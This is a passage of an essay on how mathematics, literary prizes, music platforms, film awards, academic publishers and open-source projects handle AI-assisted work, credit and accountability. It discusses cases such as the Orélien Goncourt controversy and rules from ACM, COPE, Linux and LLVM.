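The mathematician who has digested her AI proof therefore satisfies this argument almost completely. Such work can also lead to new results. Alex Kontorovich, of Rutgers University, told Quanta Magazine that a week after AI disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, people used ideas from the disproof to settle an unrelated question called the sum-product problem. This is some evidence against Collas (2026), who in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* compares disproving a conjecture to pruning a branch, which doesn't tell anyone where to look next.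 The disproof contained a construction that people could reuse, and this helped them see where to look. Collas adds that a counterexample is worth whatever it opens up, and by that measure this one was worth a lot.

Panidapu recounts a talk in which Tao divided work on a proof into generating, verifying and digesting it. Tao imagined the opposite case, in which AI had solved a problem and verified the solution, but no human expert could give a talk on it. On Thurston's view, mathematicians would then know that the theorem was true but would have gained little else.

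So the argument counts against pasting in a statement and submitting a proof that the sender can't explain, but not against language correction or AI suggestions that a person works through. It hardly applies to a novelist, because her readers don't need her to have learned anything.

How a work is made matters in one respect, because people learn by trying to solve problems. The Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He began by looking at the gaps between cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have gaps of 7, 19, 37 and 61. The gaps between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the gaps between those are always 6. He found that repeating this for nth powers eventually gives a constant gap of n × (n − 1) × … × 1. He never proved the theorem, but when his teachers reached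 this topic he understood it much better for having played with it. A chatbot could have told him the rule in a second, but students have a reason to do without some kinds of help, even where an experienced mathematician would lose little by using them.

Gowers tells the story with sympathy for the medallists, but he didn't sign. He thinks mathematicians lie on a spectrum from those who solve problems in order to understand to those who want to understand in order to solve problems, and he didn't want to tell many of them, including himself, that their temperament was wrong. Thurston met a related objection from Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, whose article had provoked his essay. Their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* warns that a mathematician of his extraordinary power should be careful about generalising from his own experience. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) adds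 that Thurston was defending his own work, which Jaffe and Quinn had cited as an example of speculative mathematics, and that people who quote him often forget this.

These objections weaken the claim that understanding is the only product of mathematics. It is still an important one, and even Gowers's problem-solvers need it to solve problems.

Nguyen questions how much mathematicians ever understood. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully understand. Mathematicians also routinely use theorems they haven't fully understood. That is true, but people wrote those pages and presumably understood the parts they wrote, so a puzzled reader could at least ask someone, whereas with a machine-made proof there may be only the machine to ask.

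The most serious difficulty for the argument is that AI might turn out to be very good at explaining its work when asked. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich who also responded to the medallists in Proofs and Prompts, asks why anyone should assume that AI will become superb at proving theorems and stay weak at the rest of mathematics. *Math after AI* predicts that AI will find abstractions that make its discoveries legible to people, though Tao's complaints about AI's mathematical prose suggest that it does not yet write clearly enough. In *If math is more than proof*, Grant Sanderson (2026), who makes popular videos about mathematics, says that a good explanation should make readers feel they could have discovered the idea themselves. A proof may open with a definition, but this kind of explanation has to show the reader the problem a definition solves before introducing it,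 and it often helps to start with an idea that is slightly wrong. No program can check whether an explanation succeeds at this, but nothing in Sanderson's description requires the explainer to be human.

An AI system might have an advantage in explaining proofs, because it could explain the same proof differently to people from different fields. At a workshop in 1980, Thurston found that he could explain some parts of a proof to topologists in two minutes, while specialists in analysis needed an hour, and that with other parts it was the other way round. If AI does come to explain proofs better than people do, Thurston's argument supports using it, because he measures success by whether people understand, whatever helped them.

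Some mathematicians would still refuse. Peter Scholze, one of the medallists who signed the statement, says in the IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics* that mathematics can thrive only in a community of human mathematicians, and that he avoids reading AI-generated text as best he can. Collas has the more practical concern that each reader must spend years rebuilding the understanding for themselves, however good the explanation is. Universities, Collas says, have always paid for theorems and teaching because they never worked out how to pay for understanding directly.

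## What publishers, prizes and platforms decided for books, songs and films

Most rules that publishers, prizes and music services have made about AI govern eligibility. A few govern credit, several cover only disclosure, and hardly any address how good an AI-assisted novel or song is. A jury can therefore reject a book it admires. In September 2026 the Goncourt Academy, which awards France's top literary prize, dropped a novel it had already chosen as a contender.

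### Books

Members of the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association nominate and vote for the Nebula Awards, which date from 1965. On 19 December 2025 the association's president, Kate Ristau, told them that the original rules "would not stand up to scrutiny in 2025" (Sanford, 2025, *SFWA changes Nebula Award rules*). The new rules barred works written wholly by a language model. If a writer had used a model at any point, the ballot would say so, and members could decide for themselves whether that mattered. Gizmodo's *Nebula Awards Yelled at Until They Completely Ban Use of AI* describes this approach as "trust the voters".

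Voters were furious, and SFWA's board amended its Nebula Awards rules within hours. *AMENDED RULES for the Nebula Awards* (2025) excludes works that language models wrote "either wholly or partially". The blog post *Which trade organization is protecting its members from a real threat* (2025) quotes a clause about works that used a model "at any point during the writing process". Writers must disclose such use when they accept a nomination, and SFWA then disqualifies the work. Three days later the board apologised for its handling of the matter. It said it had wanted to inform voters about the many forms of AI in writing, but "we actually made things worse".

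The clause on use excludes some writers whom the clause on writing would let compete, such as a novelist who asks a chatbot what sailors call a particular rope but writes the whole novel herself. Some grammar checkers now run on language models, so a writer could break the rule without noticing. The writer Erin Underwood argued in an open letter that some uses of AI should have no bearing on eligibility. Friedman (2025) reports in *Nebula Awards prohibit LLM use at any point during the writing process* that the letter had drawn nearly 150 responses by the end of December. Friedman also wonders whether people who dislike a winning work will start alleging that a machine wrote it.

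One clear advantage of the withdrawn version was that a writer could admit to minor AI help and stay on the ballot. Under the ban, a writer who admits to it is ineligible. Torvalds's point that such rules bind only honest code contributors also applies to novelists.

In January 2025 the Authors Guild, an American writers' association, introduced a "Human Authored" mark for books whose text a person wrote. Authors can still use AI for minor jobs such as checking spelling, and the Guild has not excluded anyone for using it more. The mark covers who wrote the text, not its quality, and relies on the author's word.

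Book publishers also rely on the author's word. Their contracts have long required authors to promise that a manuscript is their own original work. The guild advises members to tell their publisher if a manuscript includes an appreciable amount of AI-generated text, but sees no need for them to disclose using AI for brainstorming or copy-editing.

Since 2023, Amazon's self-publishing service has asked authors to declare AI-generated text, images and translations when they upload a book. Text that an AI tool produced counts as AI-generated even after substantial editing, so a novelist who rewrites every line of an AI draft would have to declare it, while one who has AI polish their own draft would not. This disclosure rule is weak from the reader's point of view because the declaration goes to Amazon.

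### "C'était ça ou mourir"

Thélyson Orélien, a Haitian-born writer who lives in Quebec, published the novel *C'était ça ou mourir* ("It was that or die") with Grasset in France and Les Éditions du Boréal in Canada. It follows a migrant from Haiti through a dozen countries to safety in Canada. According to allAfrica's *Une bombe nommée Thélyson Orélien* (2026), reviewers praised its imagination, power and poetry. Four hundred booksellers and 400 readers gave it the novel prize run by Fnac, a French chain of shops. It had already sold 31,914 copies, according to Actu Alt Plus' *800 jurés du prix du roman Fnac 2026* (2026).

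On 21 September, Fnac's magazine published an interview, *Thélyson Orélien, gagnant du Prix Roman Fnac* (Muratore, 2026), in which the winner said that literature becomes politically engaged when it refuses to look away. The same day, an anonymous account on X alleged that he had written the book "almost entirely" with AI, according to *Thélyson Orélien, de "phénomène littéraire" à polémique sur l'IA* (Bock, 2026). New York Times reporting, excerpted in Repeating Islands' *On Thélyson Orélien* (2026), says that other users ran the text through detectors, programs that estimate whether AI wrote something, and got results that pointed the same way. It also says Grasset answered that Orélien had begun the novel in 2017 and finished a draft in 2019, years before AI writing tools went on sale.

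A draft from 2019 would be good evidence that the story was his, but it wouldn't settle who wrote the published sentences, because Orélien says he later cut scenes, changed characters and reworked passages.

The Goncourt Academy removed the novel from its list on 25 September, four days after the first allegation. *Quebec author dropped from Goncourt amid AI, plagiarism allegations* (Glorieux, 2026) reports that the academy cited several analyses by researchers and journalists that pointed to AI, and that Orélien also faced allegations of plagiarism in earlier work. The academy said it was protecting the integrity of a prize for literature written by humans. Orélien denied using AI to write the book and called the campaign against him racially motivated, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Top French literary prize drops novel over AI allegations*. He promised a file that would prove his authorship.

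Orélien replied in detail on 13 October. He said he might have used tools for research, for instance on foreign idioms, but maintained that no machine had created a single sentence of the novel. The Montreal newspaper La Presse had found that a column he published in 2013 was almost entirely a lightly altered translation of an article from The Philippine Star. 24matins' *Thélyson Orélien nie l'IA dans son roman, mais admet des plagiats* (2026) reports that he admitted taking other writers' words in his early years in Canada and apologised without reservation. The admission makes him less credible, but he may still have written the novel himself.

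Boréal at first kept the book on sale because it had no proof either way. It then collected every working version of the manuscript and commissioned an outside analysis, which found traces of AI tags in some documents' metadata, the information stored with a file about how it was made. On 21 October Boréal announced that AI had played a part in the writing, although Orélien had assured the publisher several times that he had never used AI to create the novel. Boréal said it would not reprint the book or publish him again, and acknowledged that it didn't know how much AI he had used, Ndongo reports in *Les Éditions du Boréal rompent leurs liens avec Thélyson Orélien*. The next day Orélien still insisted that he had written the book himself, according to RTL's *Le livre a été écrit par moi* (2026).

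The public evidence supports Boréal's claim that AI was used on some of the files, but not the original allegation that AI wrote nearly everything. A tag might come from a chapter generated with a single request, or from a paragraph that somebody pasted into a chatbot to check the spelling.

A day before Boréal's announcement, the philosopher Jim Gabaret had asked critics to stop confusing plagiarism, AI help at some point in the creative process, and fully automatic generation (*C'était ça ou ne pas créer ?*, 2026). He points out that almost all the critics had associated secret AI use with plagiarism, which is a much more direct breach of copyright than the other two. He also lists uses that a fair judge would separate, including documentation, spelling, brainstorming, plot structure and the generation of whole chapters, and he prefers to answer case by case. He adds that even if Orélien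 used AI, he is still a human being who moved his readers.

Gabaret also asks whether writers have ever fully disclosed their methods. They haven't, and nobody expects a novelist to list the books whose rhythms she borrowed. But Boréal's complaint is narrower. It says it found evidence against an assurance the author had repeatedly given. A publisher can reasonably drop an author for misleading it about a minor use of AI, just as it might over a minor lie about anything else in the contract. That decision is about trust and doesn't settle whether the novel is good.

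The Fnac jurors had judged the novel on its quality, and some booksellers continued to do so. One told Franceinfo, in *Je l'ai beaucoup aimé, j'assume de le proposer*, that they had loved the book and stood by offering it to customers. By the time Bory (2026) discussed the affair in November on a podcast, *Littérature et IA*, the major prizes had excluded the novel. In the week that Boréal broke with Orélien, however, organisers in France launched a prize specifically for books written with AI, according to Qué!'s *Boréal rompe con Thélyson Orélien por usar IA* (2026).

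### A prize that kept to trust

A few months earlier the Commonwealth Foundation had responded differently to a similar suspicion. In May 2026 readers alleged that AI had generated one of the regional winners of its short story prize, and they too cited a detector's result. The foundation answered that its shortlisted writers had all stated that they used no AI. It said that it didn't run unpublished fiction through detectors, partly out of concern for the writers' consent, and that it would have to rely on trust until a reliable method existed.

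This was a suspicion, and a detector's score doesn't prove it. The Goncourt Academy had somewhat more evidence in September, since several groups had analysed the novel and the plagiarism was coming to light, but it also acted before anyone had examined the manuscript files. Acting that early may disgrace a writer who did nothing wrong, though an academy that waits may honour a machine's work. How often each happens depends on how reliable detectors are.

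### Songs

The Grammy rules are more exact than the literary ones. Since 2023 the Recording Academy, which runs the awards, has accepted only human creators as nominees. A recording may include AI material if the human contribution is "meaningful and more than de minimis" (more than trivial). The contribution must also be relevant to the category, so a songwriting award requires a real human contribution to the music or lyrics, and a performance award requires one to the performance. Nobody can receive a Grammy for the part that AI generated.

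These rules cover both eligibility and credit, and they allow ordinary technical uses. The Beatles' "Now and Then" won the Grammy for best rock performance in February 2025. Engineers had used machine learning to separate John Lennon's voice from the piano on an old home recording. Lennon did the singing, so there was no difficult question about who performed.

Bandcamp, a site where musicians sell directly to listeners, adopted a stricter rule in January 2026. It bans music and audio that AI generated "wholly or in substantial part", and it reserves the right to remove music on suspicion alone. Bandcamp's customers often buy an album to support the person who made it, so the site has more reason than most shops to care who made it. But people will disagree about what counts as a "substantial part", because a drum pattern that repeats for four minutes takes up much of a recording even if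 it may have little to do with why people like it.

Sweden's music industry association faced this difficulty in the same month, when it kept a popular song by an artist called Jacub off the national chart under a rule that excludes mainly AI-generated songs. The producers replied that experienced songwriters had spent a great deal of time on the song and had used AI as a tool. Both descriptions could be accurate, because the association was describing the sound of the record and the producers were describing the labour behind it.

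Streaming services have mostly preferred labels to bans. Deezer, a French service, began tagging albums with fully AI-generated tracks in June 2025. It keeps those tracks out of its automatic recommendations and its editors' playlists, but listeners can still search for and play them. Deezer uses its own detector, so artists can't avoid the tag by not disclosing their use of AI. Its main concern is fraud. Deezer found that bots accounted for most plays of such tracks, and since services pay royalties from a shared pool, those plays take money from other musicians.

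In September 2025, Spotify announced that artists and labels could state in a song's credits whether AI produced the vocals or instruments or helped with post-production, and said it would not demote songs for this. It also tightened its rules against spam and against imitating a singer's voice without permission, both of which people can do without AI. Listeners can learn more from Spotify's credits than from Deezer's tag, but only if whoever uploads the song chooses to fill them in.

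### The Velvet Sundown

Spotify's announcement came after a summer of publicity about the Velvet Sundown, a 1970s-style rock band with no known concerts or interviews. The band appeared on streaming services in June 2025, released two albums within weeks and passed a million monthly listeners on Spotify. Listeners noticed that the four musicians in its publicity pictures looked computer-generated, and Deezer's detector flagged the music as AI-generated.

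An account on X that claimed to represent the band denied that the band used AI. Then a man who called himself Andrew Frelon told Rolling Stone that he was the band's spokesman and that it had used Suno, a program that generates songs. He soon admitted that he had no connection to the band and had been running a hoax. His claim was therefore not evidence, but it turned out to be roughly right about AI, because in early July the band's own Spotify page began describing it as a "synthetic music project guided by human creative direction", composed, voiced and illustrated with the support of AI.

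According to that statement, AI was used in every part of the work and a person directed it, but the statement doesn't describe what that direction involved. Someone may have spent weeks choosing among hundreds of tracks, or only an afternoon. Spotify left the music up because it had no rule requiring bands to declare AI use, and a third album followed within days.

Orélien lost a publisher and his place on the Goncourt list, though nobody could establish how much AI he had used. The Velvet Sundown lost very little after admitting to extensive use, partly because Spotify had never promised listeners that its musicians were human. Many people also play background music without wondering who made it, whereas readers of a novel about fleeing Haiti, by a man who had left Haiti, had reason to think he was writing about something he knew.

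### Films

In March 2025 Adrien Brody won the Oscar for best actor for *The Brutalist*, whose makers had used AI to correct vowels and consonants in his Hungarian dialogue. The following month the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which awards the Oscars, adopted a rule that such tools "neither help nor harm the chances of achieving a nomination" and that voters should consider how far a human was at the heart of the creative authorship.

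The two halves of this rule are hard to reconcile. If AI made so many choices that no human was at the heart of the film, its use has harmed the film's chances. The sensible reading is that voters should ignore the use of a tool and consider what was left for people to do. The rule is unusual because it guides how voters judge merit, while most others only set who may enter.

In May 2026 the Academy added stricter conditions for its acting and screenplay awards. An acting nominee must be a human who performed the role and consented to its use, and a screenplay must have a human author. Under these rules, a film with an AI-generated lead can still compete for best picture, but the lead can't compete for best actress.

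The Writers Guild of America won terms on AI and credit after its 2023 strike, two years before the Academy said anything on the subject. Under those terms, an AI system can't be a writer, and its output doesn't count as literary material. Studios must tell a writer when material they hand over came from AI, and they can't require a writer to use AI.

The rule's purpose was largely financial. Hollywood studios pay less for rewriting a script than for writing an original one, and the first writer keeps a strong claim to credit. Without the rule, a studio could have generated a poor first draft with AI and paid a person the lower rate to fix it. Because the guild disregards the AI draft, the person who fixes it gets the credit and pay of a first writer.

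The guild's rule protects writers well, but it can misdescribe who did what. If the novelist from the previous section, who rewrote every line of an AI draft but kept its plot, were a screenwriter, she would get full credit, including for the plot. Amazon would classify the same manuscript as AI-generated. The two answers don't contradict each other, because the guild is deciding who gets paid and Amazon is asking where the text came from, but a reader couldn't learn from either one what she did.

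### One song under each rule

Suppose a woman writes the words to a song, asks an AI system for melodies, chooses one, and records herself singing it with her band. The table shows how the Nebula and Writers Guild rules would apply to songs by analogy.

| Rule | What it governs | Where the line falls | Her song |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nebula Awards | Eligibility | Any use of a language model | Out |
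| "Human Authored" mark | Provenance label for books | Human text, minor help allowed | Her words could carry it in a printed collection |
| Grammys | Eligibility and credit | Meaningful human part, relevant to the category | In, for her words and her singing |
| Bandcamp | Eligibility | Substantial AI part | Probably out |
| Swedish chart | Eligibility | Mainly AI-generated | Probably in |
| Deezer | Label and recommendations | Fully AI-generated track | Probably no tag |
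| Spotify | Disclosure | None, the artist decides what to declare | In, with a credit if she adds one |
| Oscars, 2025 rule | Quality | A human at the heart of the authorship | In, and voters weigh her part |
| Writers Guild | Credit | AI is never a writer | Full credit to her |

Bandcamp's result is the hardest to predict because the wording of its ban doesn't settle whether her song is allowed. A melody is surely a substantial part of a song, so she would have to sell it elsewhere. But she could answer that Bandcamp bans music and audio that AI "generated", and that five people in a rented room generated every sound on the recording.

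If she also has the AI system sing and play the song, she can no longer win a Grammy for performance, but she can still win one for songwriting because she wrote all the words. Deezer's detector examines sound, so it would now probably tag the track as fully AI-generated. The Swedish chart would probably exclude the track.

Suppose instead that she hums her own melody and asks a chatbot for the words. A band records the song, so there is no AI-generated audio for Deezer's detector to find. Spotify's announced list covers vocals, instruments and post-production, with no obvious place to declare the lyrics. Yet anyone who loved the song because they believed a ferryman's daughter wrote the words would have more reason to feel cheated than listeners to either of the other versions.

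## The view that a named human must answer for the work

Academic publishers and many software projects rely on authors' assurances, as Boréal did with Thélyson Orélien, but most of them let people use AI. They ask a named person to understand the work and be accountable for it, which means answering for its errors and harms and putting them right.

Accountability affects trust more than quality. A false lemma is still false no matter how careful the person who signed it was. But a reader who finds a mistake in signed work knows whom to write to, and someone whose reputation depends on the work has a reason to check it before publishing.

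### Why an AI system can't be an author

The usual ban on AI authors comes from the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals and publishers. COPE (2023) argues in three steps.

1. An author must be able to take responsibility for the submitted work.
2. An AI tool can't take responsibility for anything.
3. So an AI tool can't be an author.

COPE adds that an AI tool can't declare whether it has a conflict of interest or manage copyright and licence agreements, because it isn't a legal entity. Most publishers follow this position, according to *Authorship in the AI Age*, and the American Mathematical Society adopted COPE's statement in its *Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

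The legal reasons are weaker than the first argument, because somebody else could fill in the forms. The first argument depends on what taking responsibility involves. A chatbot can answer questions about a proof and often repair a mistake once someone points it out. But it has no reputation or job to lose, and it won't write to the journal if it later notices an error. A reader commenting on *Quick clarification on authorship* wrote that holding software accountable currently makes no sense, because accountability makes no meaningful difference to it. Pennock (2024), in *AI and Responsible Authorship*, similarly sees scientific authorship less as writing a paper than as authorizing it as a fair account of the evidence.

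The Association for Computing Machinery, a large society that publishes computer science research, also bans listing AI systems as authors, but sets out more detailed requirements. ACM (2023) requires every author to be an identifiable human being, to have made a substantial intellectual contribution, and to take full responsibility for all the content. An AI system fails the first requirement by definition, so that requirement can't explain why the ban is right. An AI system might well meet the second, since the contributions ACM has in mind include design, analysis and drafting. The actual reason for the ban is the same as COPE's, that an AI system can't take responsibility for the work.

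These tests can also exclude people. Suppose someone pastes an open problem into a chatbot and submits the paper that comes back. The chatbot can't be an author, and the person has made no substantial intellectual contribution, so nobody qualifies, even if the person promises to answer for the paper. ACM's authorship rule would in effect make the paper ineligible.

A company can't be the author under ACM's rules either, because ACM doesn't permit collective authorship. COPE's reasons, however, don't rule out a company, which is a legal entity and can sign a licence. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the company's byline on the unit distance paper by saying that the result was an achievement of everyone there, not just of the people at the end of the process. That may be a fair way to share the credit, but a reader with a question about the paper needs a person who has read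 the part in question.

*Responsibility is not required for authorship* (2025), a reply to COPE in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, accepts that AI systems can't be answerable but denies that an author has to be. ACM's own rules support this view, because they allow someone who qualifies as an author but dies before publication to be listed if their family or estate agrees, even though that person can no longer answer questions about the paper. ACM could reply that the dead author answered for the work while alive, and that the surviving co-authors can do so now. That reply is sensible, but it suggests that readers mainly need one living person who can answer for the work, which leaves room to list other authors who can't.

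COPE and ACM disagree about disclosure. COPE asks authors who used AI for writing, images or data to say which tool they used and how. ACM also required disclosure in 2023, but authors no longer have to disclose help with writing. *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools*, the rules of the computing education conference SIGCSE TS, quotes the new text. ACM still requires authors to describe in detail any AI use in the research itself, such as generating data or writing code that the conclusions depend on. It holds every named author accountable for problematic content, whatever its source, and may reject or retract the whole paper.

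*ACM's New AI Policy Is Almost Right* (2026), a blog post by a researcher who will co-chair an ACM conference, welcomes the change. The researcher argues that readers learn almost nothing from a sentence such as "We used ChatGPT to improve the writing", because the tool may have removed typos or rewritten every sentence. At the end, the researcher discloses that an AI system wrote most of the post, in about an hour including proofreading, and takes full responsibility for it. On the accountability view, this is proper as long as the researcher can defend its claims.

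### The Leiden Declaration

In September 2025 about 60 people from ten countries, including mathematicians, philosophers and historians, met at Leiden University to discuss the mechanization of mathematical research. A working group of 16 then spent eight months drafting a statement. Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist in the group, told Scientific American (*Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*) that no other writing project had involved "so much debate for such a short text". The group published the Leiden Declaration (2026) on 2 June.

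The International Mathematical Union, the main worldwide organisation for mathematics, endorsed the Leiden Declaration the same day. Its secretary general, Christoph Sorger, wrote in IMU (2026) that he didn't expect every colleague to agree with every sentence. More than 130 people had signed the declaration by the time of publication, according to Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics*, and 4,445 had signed by 24 November. *Nature* endorsed it "wholeheartedly" in an editorial, according to the declaration's *News* page. The Mathlib Initiative, which supports a large library of formal proofs, called it a timely wake-up call.

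The group asks mathematicians to add a section to their papers called "Tool and computational resource disclosure", which should list language models, proof assistants and other mathematical software. This is wider than COPE's rule, and it has the advantage that authors who fill it in aren't admitting to anything unusual. Referees who use AI, where the publisher allows it, should explain how and take responsibility for any significant recommendation they make.

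Responsibility for correctness "remains exclusively with the human authors", and it covers citations as well as proofs. Language models often reproduce published ideas without attribution, so the group wants authors to actively look for the sources and to say in the paper if they can't find them. For example, a mathematician whose chatbot suggests removing a point with at most one link should look for the textbook that the trick probably comes from.

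The group writes under the heading "Affirm the humanity of authorship" that credit and responsibility belong to humans and "should not be given to automated systems". It adds that AI may obscure the collective human labour behind a result but doesn't replace it.

The part about responsibility follows from COPE's argument, but the part about credit follows only if credit and blame must always go to the same party. Michael Harris, a member of the working group, calls the position on authorship a political statement, not a logical deduction. This seems right, so someone can accept all of the declaration's recommendations on correctness and still want to credit a machine.

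The rest of the declaration consists mostly of recommendations for institutions. Mathematical societies should consider requiring human descriptions of the central arguments in AI proofs, and should insist on peer review even when a company has announced a result in a press release. They should also oppose the use of mathematicians' work as training data without consent. Governments should regulate the AI industry and pay for public computing facilities, and companies that work with mathematicians should let their employees speak openly about company policy. Individual mathematicians should weigh the uses of their work in war and surveillance. Because people sign the whole text, the 4,445 signatures don't show how many mathematicians care about any one of these recommendations.

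### Linux, LLVM and the Electronic Frontier Foundation

It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that Linux developers agreed at their 2025 Maintainers Summit that a human should be accountable for every change, that tools should be disclosed, and that purely machine-generated submissions are not welcome. One of the developers, Sasha Levin, promised to write the rules down but did not commit to enforcing them.

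The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants*, released with Linux 7.0, bars AI agents from adding a "Signed-off-by" line to code. Contributors to the kernel, the core of the operating system, add this line with their name to certify that they have the right to submit the code, and only a human can legally make that certification. The person who submits the code must review everything the AI generated, check the licences and take full responsibility.

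A second tag recorded the AI's help. In Linux 7.0 it was "Assisted-by", followed by the name of the agent and the version of the model. By September 2026 the Linux kernel developers had shortened it to "Assisted-by: LLM", optionally followed by specialised analysis tools. The short form is easier to fill in but less useful, because maintainers who discover that a model makes a particular mistake can no longer search for the changes it helped to write. The early November version of the rules has no section on the tag, though it refers readers to separate guidelines on generated content.

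Under the Linux kernel rules, an AI assistant used to find bugs must also try to reproduce any bug that isn't trivial, write a fix, test it, and report whatever it couldn't test. It must never send anything to the maintainers itself, so a person always decides whether to submit the report.

LLVM, a project that makes compilers (software that turns source code into programs a computer can run), calls its rule "human in the loop". Contributors may use any tool, but they must read and review all AI-generated code or text before asking anyone else to look at it, and must be able to answer questions about it. LLVM wants labels on contributions with substantial AI content so that reviewers know what they are reading. It says it doesn't want to track which parts of the software AI generated, whereas the kernel developers introduced their tag partly to follow how AI's role was changing.

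LLVM also states that the contributor "is always the author". This makes more sense as a decision about who will answer for the code than as a claim about who composed it, which would sometimes be false. Other projects have borrowed LLVM's wording. webpack's *AI Usage Policy* copies it closely, and PROJ's *AI/LLM tool policy* adds a disclosure checkbox and treats lying to a reviewer about AI use as a violation.

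The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group that maintains several open-source tools, introduced its policy on AI-assisted contributions in February 2026. EFF thinks a blanket ban would be impractical to enforce because so many people use language models. Instead, it requires contributors to disclose their use and to understand the code they submit. When they don't understand it, maintainers end up rewriting changes they meant to review. Contributors may use AI to write code, but EFF wants them to write the comments and documentation themselves, according to Briefly's *EFF policy says bots can code but humans must write the docs*. Having to explain code in their own words is an easy test of whether they understand it.

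### What a contributor must be able to explain

LLVM strongly recommends that contributors write their own descriptions of changes, using tools only to translate or copy-edit them. A description should cover the motivation, the approach, the expected impact and any open questions. The table applies these headings to the calendar fix and to the lemma about loops in networks.

| To explain | Calendar fix | Lemma |
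|---|---|---|
| Motivation | The program leaves off the last day of each month. | The larger proof needs a closed loop at this point. |
| Approach | A loop in the code stopped a day early, so the fix moves its end. | Remove points with at most one link until every point has two, then walk along the links. |
| Expected impact | Reminders that use the same list of days will change too. | Every later result that uses the lemma depends on it. |
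| Open questions | Nobody has tested 29 February. | A network with no points has no loop, so the statement should exclude it. |

Reviewers' questions test understanding more than the description does. A referee might ask why the removals can't continue until nothing is left. Someone who understands the proof can answer that after each removal there are still at least as many links as points. If a link has to join two different points, a single point has no links, so the removals must stop before only one point is left. Someone who only pasted in the statement would have to ask the chatbot. LLVM discourages contributors from passing reviewers' comments to a language model like this, because they learn nothing from it.

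Contributors can meet these requirements without understanding a whole compiler. LLVM advises newcomers to begin with small changes they can fully understand. It also forbids using AI on problems it has set aside for beginners, since those problems are meant for learning.

Kyverno, a software project for enforcing rules on how companies run their programs, uses the slogan "Own your commit" (a commit is a saved change to the code). CNCF, the foundation that hosts the project, says ownership includes verifying that the change is correct and taking responsibility for what happens afterwards. In Kozminski University's *Who is responsible for knowledge created with AI*, Professor Morgan-Thomas proposes much the same test for papers, arguing that publishers should ask whether researchers can defend their claims and worry less about which tools they used.

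### The author as the person who can answer

Denmark's culture minister, Zenia Stampe, recently told the entrepreneur Martin Thorborg on television that he hadn't written his autobiography himself, because he had used AI. In *AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship*, Bjerre (2026) calls this "the wrong arithmetic" because it assumes that whatever a machine adds to a book reduces the human's share. Bjerre thinks people should ask how the work was divided and how that affected the person's judgement.

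Bjerre borrows Barthes's point that no writer is the sole origin of a text, since everyone writes in a language they didn't invent. He also borrows the philosopher Michel Foucault's idea that naming an author is a custom that can change over time. A culture uses this custom to connect a text with someone who can be called on to answer for it. On this account, Thorborg is the author of his autobiography if he can explain and defend what it contains.

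In Plato's *Phaedrus*, King Thamus warns that writing will weaken people's memories. Bjerre thinks Thamus was partly right but failed to see that writing would let people develop an argument over hundreds of pages and several centuries. Socrates also complains in the dialogue that a written text can't defend itself and only repeats the same words when someone questions it. Bjerre points out that a language model does respond, which makes it useful to a writer who wants to test an argument while still forming it. Answering for a text must therefore require more than the ability to reply, since otherwise the chatbot would qualify as an author.

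Bjerre's evidence comes from medicine. In a 2026 study, 70 clinicians worked through diagnostic cases and scored 75% on average with conventional resources. They scored 82% when AI gave a second opinion, and 85% when it gave the first opinion and they evaluated it. He concludes that outside help can improve professional judgement while the doctor remains responsible. The figures support the claim about judgement, but they don't show how often the doctors caught the AI's mistakes, which matters more for whether their responsibility meant anything. The study was also designed to generate hypotheses, so its results are provisional.

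Stampe may still have a point about credit. *Determining Accountability in AI-Assisted Scholarship* (O'Driscoll and McGreal, 2026) builds on the sociologist Erving Goffman's distinction between the person who speaks some words, the person who composed them and the person whose position they express. Like Agassi with his ghostwritten memoir, Thorborg could be committed to every sentence of his book without having composed them all. Bjerre and Stampe could both be right, because they use the word "author" for different roles.

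### When a signature means little

Anyone can sign their name to a piece of work, including the people who submitted AI proofs of Erdős problems that they weren't qualified to check. If a reader finds a gap in one of those proofs, the person who submitted it can apologise or withdraw the proof, but can't fix the gap without the AI.

Holding a signer responsible also means little if they have no real chance to check the work. Suppose an employer asks a programmer to approve 200 AI-written changes a day. She understands the code, but she can't examine each change in two minutes. When something breaks, she takes the blame for a decision her employer made. A fair rule would also hold the employer responsible. ACM's rule for papers is more limited. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* says that all co-authors take full responsibility for everything, though they may receive different penalties for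 misconduct.

*ACM's New AI Policy Is Almost Right* raises a harder case, in which an automated research system chooses the datasets, writes the code, discards failed experiments and drafts the paper, and the authors may not know every decision it made. The post compares this to using Excel, which most researchers trust without knowing how it performs each calculation. It concedes that AI research agents haven't yet earned the same trust, and proposes detailed logs of prompts, code changes, failed runs and discarded results. The authors could check these logs, and others could use them later to find out what went wrong. But someone has to read them, and the log of a 20-hour session may be longer than the paper.

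A better reply from defenders of the view is that a person can answer for a result without following every step, as long as they have good grounds for relying on it. LLVM gives the example of a contribution that comes with a proof from Alive2, a program that checks whether a compiler's changes to code preserve its meaning. The contributor must still know what Alive2 proved and whether the proof covers the change. They should also promise no more than they have checked. A mathematician could write that a program verified the proof, that she confirmed the formal statement matches the theorem, and that she doesn't understand the middle section. A referee would learn more from this than from a promise to take full responsibility.

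These rules seem easier to apply in software than in mathematics. A maintainer can question a contributor before accepting a change and refuse it if the answers are poor. A journal can do the same through its referees, but many of them don't check the proof closely enough to know what to ask.

### An AI as co-author, with humans responsible

Another reader of *Quick clarification on authorship* proposes that ACM let people list an AI system as a co-author that bears no responsibility. The reader agrees that an AI can't be the only author. ACM already makes every human author responsible for the whole paper, including the parts a machine wrote, so there would still be people to hold to account. Readers would also learn from the byline that a machine did a large part of the work.

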